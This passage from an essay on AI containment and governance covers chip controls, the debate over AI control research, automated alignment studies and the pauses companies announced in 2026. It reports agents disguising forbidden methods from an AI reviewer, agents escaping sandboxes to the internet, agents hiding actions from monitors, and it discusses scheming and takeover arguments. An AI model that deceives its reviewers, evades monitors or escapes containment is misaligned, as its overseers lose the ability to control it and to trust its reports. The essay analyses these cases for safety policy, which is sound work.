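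Restrictions on chip sales come closer to a structural constraint, because they limit what a developer can physically do. Bessent also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The US government has nevertheless licensed sales of some powerful chips, such as Nvidia's H200. These restrictions slow Chinese developers but not American ones, so by themselves they could lengthen the US lead without restraining the most capable systems.

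None of the adopted measures could reliably stop a company from running a dangerous model on its own servers. The proposed MIRI treaty could do so if governments extended its monitoring from training to use, but Scher and colleagues warn that this would be much more intrusive. There is little sign of agreement on anything so strong. VOA reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", while Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

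### What chip controls could still do

Chips are still worth controlling because most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all the best chips. Barnett recommends keeping it that way, for example by building location tracking into new chips, limiting exports of chip-making equipment and encouraging small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it. These steps would cost far less than halting development and would leave governments able to halt it later.

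Governments could know where nearly all advanced AI chips are and still miss enough to train a frontier model. If the world had 10 million of these chips and governments could account for 99% of them, the remaining 100,000 would be enough, provided someone could bring them together or spread the training over several sites.

Even a released model can be hard to use at scale. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the model needs at least eight top-end chips to run, according to Tom's Hardware. Mozilla's configuration for serving it uses 64 or more chips. On the general index Mozilla used, the best open model that fitted on one server was 10 points below the top score, and the best that fitted on a single chip was 23 points below. A criminal group could rent eight chips to attack one company, but it could not automate AI research on the scale of a large developer. Limits on chips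 therefore protect better against runaway research than against a single break-in.

This protection is also temporary. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year. If that continues, a dangerous ability that needs a server today might run on a good home computer by the end of next year, and nobody has proposed a tolerable way to monitor home computers.

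Strict limits would meet strong resistance well before that point. *Open Models are the United Front of AI*, a humorous Chinese commentary by FuneralAI that strongly favours open models, reports that the US government planned to restrict American companies' use of them after Kimi K3 came out. More than 270 companies and organisations, including Nvidia and Microsoft, signed a letter in support of open models, and the government did not ban K3. Under the MIRI treaty, such companies would have to give up much more, including training any model as large as K3's 2025 predecessors.

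## What the time would have to achieve

Sandboxes, approvals and limits on chips all delay the point at which people can no longer contain a dangerous system. The delay is worthwhile only if, by the time it ends, developers have learned to build successors they can trust, defences have improved enough to contain the next generation too, or governments have agreed to stop or slow AI development.

Better defences lengthen the period, and so does an agreement for as long as countries keep to it. Both leave people with the same problem later, so they depend on someone eventually working out how to make much more capable systems trustworthy. Scher and colleagues, for example, want their treaty to hold off superintelligence until people can build it safely. Many plans give AI a large part of the alignment research, because AI systems work quickly and developers can run many copies. These plans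 need systems that are capable enough to help but weak enough to contain while they do so. Researchers disagree about whether such systems can exist.

### Capable enough to help, too weak to rebel

One critic of these plans set out the case against them in an online essay. It starts from a thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, about AI systems that outdo the best human experts in AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other work done on a computer. The critic's argument has five steps:

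1. Systems like these, running fast and in large numbers, might already be able to take over the world.
2. Weaker systems might not be, but any system able to solve alignment could also ask itself why it should.
3. It would discover that its goals differed from its developers'. Instructions are full of conflicts and trade-offs, and a system good at resolving them would be good at examining its own aims. It would also spend the equivalent of years thinking about what motivates AI systems.
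4. Its goals would in fact differ, because developers can train a system to be competent but not to be good. If they could do both, they would not need its help.
5. Even if some level of capability were high enough for the research and too low for a rebellion, it would be a small target, and companies in a race would go straight past it.

Greenblatt agreed that if people handed all safety research over to a group of misaligned AI systems, those systems could take over, almost by definition. But he thought people could get a lot of useful work out of weaker systems while keeping them under control. He assumed these weaker systems would do the work even if they knew they were misaligned.

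He rejected the fourth step because systems only slightly better than the best human experts might be much easier to align than vastly superhuman ones. He thought developers could plausibly keep such systems from scheming (secretly working against their developers), through dedicated effort or even by default. The systems would have to pursue the intended aims reliably when people trusted them with safety research, including on open-ended tasks that are hard to check, but they would not have to share human values completely. Weaker systems could help people make them this reliable.

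The two therefore agree that a system able to do all the research would be dangerous if it were misaligned, but they disagree about what partial progress is worth. The critic thinks partial alignment does almost nothing to make more capable systems safer, because any misalignment would give a capable system a reason to seize power. Greenblatt thinks a system can be aligned well enough for a particular job and can then help with the next one. Another participant compared alignment to an excavation, in which more shovelling will clear the site if it is all sand but not if there is bedrock underneath.

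The critic's third step proves less than it seems to. A system that knows its aims differ from its developers' might still do good work if the developers could check the results and would notice a refusal. It could more easily withhold effort where the results were hard to check. How much misaligned systems can contribute therefore depends largely on how much alignment research people can check.

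Partial help can also be very valuable and still not be enough. Suppose people would need ten years to align the next generation without AI help, and AI could do 80% of the work ten times as fast. The project would then take 2.8 years. Even infinitely fast AI would leave two years of human work, which is longer than the 18-month containable period in the earlier example.

### Research that only looks right

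A system could also give bad help without scheming. Wentworth (2025), in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, argues that most of the risk comes from superintelligence and relatively little from the first very useful AI systems. He considers 2% to 20% a sensible probability that those early systems scheme successfully, but expects most catastrophes to happen later and in a different way.

In his typical case, a company asks an early system how to align superintelligence. The system produces "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Nobody can test the answer on a real superintelligence without risking everyone's life, and the company's safety team has little experience with anything similar. The company believes the problem is solved and goes ahead.

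The obvious checks might not help. If the researchers ask the system to find faults in its own proposal, it may produce arguments with subtle loopholes, because an argument that convinces these researchers is much easier to find than a real solution. A flattering system might tell them that their favourite idea will work. Even if they correctly establish that the system is not scheming, they might trust an answer that it got wrong by mistake.

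More gradual progress does not remove the problem. Each generation of AI systems would have to align the next, so people would depend on every handover going well. If each of five handovers had an independent 90% chance of going well, all five would go well only about 59% of the time.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the main proponents of control, called this a reasonable account of the limitations of control research. But he did not think it justified giving control less than about 20% of all safety research effort. He thought it was clearly good to stop early systems from escaping or massively sabotaging research, whatever happened later. He also counted getting useful research out of scheming systems as part of the control problem, though researchers had mostly studied how to prevent concentrated catastrophes because that was technically simpler. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that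 they had found their real disagreement but not argued it out. Wentworth expected scheming by early systems to be either unlikely or relatively easy to fix, and Shlegeris expected the opposite.

Wentworth's argument is a persuasive warning that containment is not enough, but it is a weak reason to neglect containment, because a company cannot get even mediocre alignment research from a system that has sabotaged the experiments. His argument implies that even with a contained, cooperative and productive AI researcher, people would still need ways to recognise a wrong answer, and would have to develop them while containment lasted.

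Another participant objected that methods for getting useful research out of AI would speed up work on superintelligence at least as much as work on alignment. Shlegeris replied that this objection applies to most alignment plans that do not include a pause, and that control was never meant to be a complete plan. Someone else suggested that control might help safety more, because scheming systems would be more likely to hold back on safety research. This is also plausible because capability research has clearer measures of success, so poor work there would be easier to notice.

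### Why safety work cannot wait for an AI scientist

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Boaz Barak predicts that there will be no buffer between the arrival of expert AI scientists and the wide use of agents, because AI develops unevenly. A system can be at graduate level in one subject and at school level in another. Some industries adopt AI quickly, while regulation or a low tolerance for errors slows others. Several companies and countries are also developing it at once. He expects that by the time a superhuman safety researcher exists, AI will already be doing work where mistakes can cause great harm.

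He also doubts that AI safety is missing just a single brilliant idea. He expects it to resemble computer security, which depends on many imperfect layers of protection and on infrastructure that people have to build in advance. An AI that finds software flaws is much less useful if nobody has a secure way to distribute the fixes. Adoption can take even longer than discovery. Researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for verifying data, in 1996, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020.

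Barak therefore rejects using AI for safety first and for everything else later. He wants developers to always spend a fixed, sufficiently large share of their computing power on safety research, monitoring and repairs. This approach doesn't depend on anyone noticing when the containable period begins. But if the same computing power brings less progress in alignment than in capability, the gap between them will still widen.

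### What automated researchers can do so far

Recent studies provide direct evidence that AI can do some alignment research. In a 2026 study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, AI agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A broader study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, followed in August. In it, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery, power seeking and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

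Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and had another AI check the code. They then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and shared the results with one another. They could repeat this for up to 48 hours. The agents could not see the test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

The main measure was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

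(score after training − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Anthropic reports that the agents' work on deception closed 85% of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human ideas. For a model that originally scored 40 out of 100, closing 85% of the gap would mean reaching 91. The best method for each of the ten failures also improved results on a test the agents had not known about, and these gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

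The human ideas came from 28 researchers, each with at least a year's experience in AI safety and a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas as the agents could. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which must have been lucky. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error of about 3 points, the highest-scoring one would look roughly 8 points better than it was.

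The check for side effects was fairly loose. The test of following precise instructions was so small that a method could be rejected only if the score dropped by more than about 11 to 13 points. The trained models scored worse in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

A smaller experiment is closer to what a developer would have to do during the containable period. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early Opus scored 65% on an alignment audit. The released version, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. The result is impressive for so little work, but Sonnet and Opus were only 2 points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or less than two months of progress at recent rates.

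The agents also cheated in 39 of their 1,601 attempts. In most of these they re-ran the same model hoping for a luckier score, but in some they tried to get a forbidden method past the AI that reviewed their plans by disguising it. Chen and colleagues did not report any result of this cheating as a success. But the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the same checks might do much worse against a scheming system.

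These results count against the claim that only a system able to rebel could do useful alignment research. Opus 4.8 found methods that experienced people had not proposed, and nobody has shown that it could take over anything. But the results do little to answer Wentworth, because Chen and colleagues chose problems with reliable tests. They warn that their findings may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise, which is where Wentworth expects slop to cause harm.

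If both alignment and capability research are automated, alignment could fall behind because capability research often gets feedback sooner. Some alignment failures might appear only after an agent has worked for several days, and researchers might need many such runs to observe them reliably. A developer could do 144 half-hour runs in the time one three-day run takes. Agents doing alignment research would also have no test to improve on for failures that nobody has identified yet.

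### Years wanted, weeks obtained

The time all this would take depends on how difficult alignment is, which nobody knows. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, instead asks how much time different levels of political will could provide. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort.

| Plan | Time for safety work | Where the time comes from |
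|---|---|---|
| A | About 10 years | Strong international cooperation |
| B | 1 to 3 years | The US government secures a lead for its developers |
| C | 2 to 9 months | The leading company spends its lead on safety |
| D | Little or none | A small team inside a company gets some computing power and little other support |

Greenblatt thinks most effort should go into making Plans C and D work better because people are likely to need them, though he considers Plan A much safer. Under Plan C, the company would use its few months to hand research over to AI systems that it had aligned quickly and perhaps in what he calls a "janky" way.

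Others have asked for periods near the upper end of this range. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's proposal for a verified agreement between the United States and China. It would ban the fastest kinds of automated AI research, so that superintelligence arrived around 2040 rather than within a few years. According to Rodriguez and Cox, people would spend a cautious decade solving alignment, but the economy would still roughly double every year. Even a long delay to superintelligence could therefore leave institutions very little time to adjust to the systems already in use.

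In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for "an extra year or two". The pauses companies have announced are far shorter.

| Company | Length | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Two weeks | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 11 days | Training and most internal use of its most capable models |
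| Anthropic, from November 2026 | At least six weeks | The first stage of training for its next model |

OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer than the two weeks in August, but said it had not paused all research, training or products. The September pause ended when training resumed on 1 October, though the company announced this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

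If these three pauses had happened one after another and had stopped the whole industry, they would have given the world 67 days, which is barely enough for the shortest version of Plan C and less than 2% of the decade in Plan A. They covered only parts of the work at two companies, so they gave the world much less time.

OpenAI spent the September pause mainly on defences. It had teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted environments, and they got out, moved between systems and reached the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it fixed these flaws and found no easy route to the internet that also hid the agents' activity from monitors. The day before OpenAI's announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported that an earlier review had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their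 actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

Eleven days was evidently long enough to find and repair serious security flaws, but it seems very unlikely to have been long enough to learn much about aligning a more capable model. Pauses this short can extend the containment period by improving defences, but they are a poor substitute for the research that has to be finished before it ends.

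### Who can afford to wait?

Anthropic is using its delay for security and alignment. It has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety work and is moving more than 100 other staff, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It has also dealt with more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the lost time. The company says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

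Outsiders cannot independently check this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Its products had also kept appearing on schedule. The commentary accepts that some delay probably happened, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

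Competition limits how much longer such a delay could last. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that waits longer than its lead is no longer holding back the most capable systems. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI also said that its September pause set it back against competitors, and called for common standards so that careful companies would not fall behind.

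Promises to pause are vulnerable to the same pressure. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Even so, the November delay shows that Anthropic is still willing to slow down by choice.

Anthropic has also started waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. If a developer finished a new model every four months and could do no capability research during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by about 11%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by about 50% to 75%. The real effect would be smaller because researchers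 could continue with the previous model. The rule still addresses the right problem, because it slows the feedback loop that could make the containable period very short.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, have proposed a limit on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would need further safeguards before crossing each threshold. In effect, they would be trying to keep capability below the level at which containment fails, but someone would have to know where that level is.

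Amodei rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on how people build and govern AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees with Amodei about the time needed. He does not think people are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI helping. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

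Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an agreement with China. If that failed, he would have developers resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. Lifland works with Kokotajlo, so his estimate is not independent support for the 2040 plan. But OpenAI, which has a commercial reason to be optimistic, also says it "cannot assume" alignment and safety will keep pace with capability. Nobody has given a good argument that a few months would be enough.

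### Would more visible failures help?

If people need more time than companies will voluntarily give them, governments may have to act, and governments often act after accidents. One critic of control research argued online that good containment could therefore be harmful. Aviation became safer partly because fatal crashes forced countries to regulate it, even where people in the industry already knew about the problems. If containment prevents small and medium-sized AI accidents, the public may see no serious failure until a system is capable enough to cause a catastrophe. A company that catches its own model misbehaving might fix the problem quietly and carry on.

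A defender of control research replied that most dangerous behaviour would never cause a visible accident. A system might sabotage research or start an unmonitored copy of itself inside the company. Containment measures include looking for such behaviour, and without them the company might never find out. The defender also expected a scheming system to avoid obvious damage until it had a good chance of success. On this view, leaving out the safeguards would give up a great deal of protection for warnings that might not come.

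The 2026 breaches give both sides some support. OpenAI's first pause followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI said that recent developments and rapid progress in its own research had made better safeguards more urgent. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September the leaders of the four biggest AI companies all endorsed slower development within a nine-hour period. It is hard to imagine this happening so quickly if every test had stayed in its sandbox. But capabilities had also been rising fast, so the breaches were not the only cause.

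Anthropic also learned from its breaches. It admitted that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe, and it has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with a faulty set-up and no legitimate solution. This supports the view that people learn from real failures what their tests have missed. However, Anthropic learned of the first three failures only by searching its records for them.

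The political reaction was much weaker than one would expect from the argument from aviation. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers had mixed views on the September call. By early December, no government had required frontier developers to slow down. Perhaps the breaches did too little harm to provoke a stronger reaction. A worse accident might produce stronger laws, but nobody could control how bad it would be, and the system responsible might be much harder to stop than the agents of 2026.

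An incident can also cause a pause without doing much damage. When an OpenAI agent escaped to the internet in September, the company contained the escape but still stopped training for almost as long as it did after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic delayed its next model without any incident. Companies, at least, can respond to failures that their safeguards have caught.

Governments and the public can respond to such failures only if they hear about them. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and Amodei wants the law to make developers report serious incidents publicly. If such a law also covered attempts that containment had stopped, people would get many of the warnings without the accidents. It would do less to produce the tools for slowing AI development, which *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by AI company employees,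 describes as still missing. Unless those tools were ready, a government convinced by the next warning would spend much of the remaining time building them.
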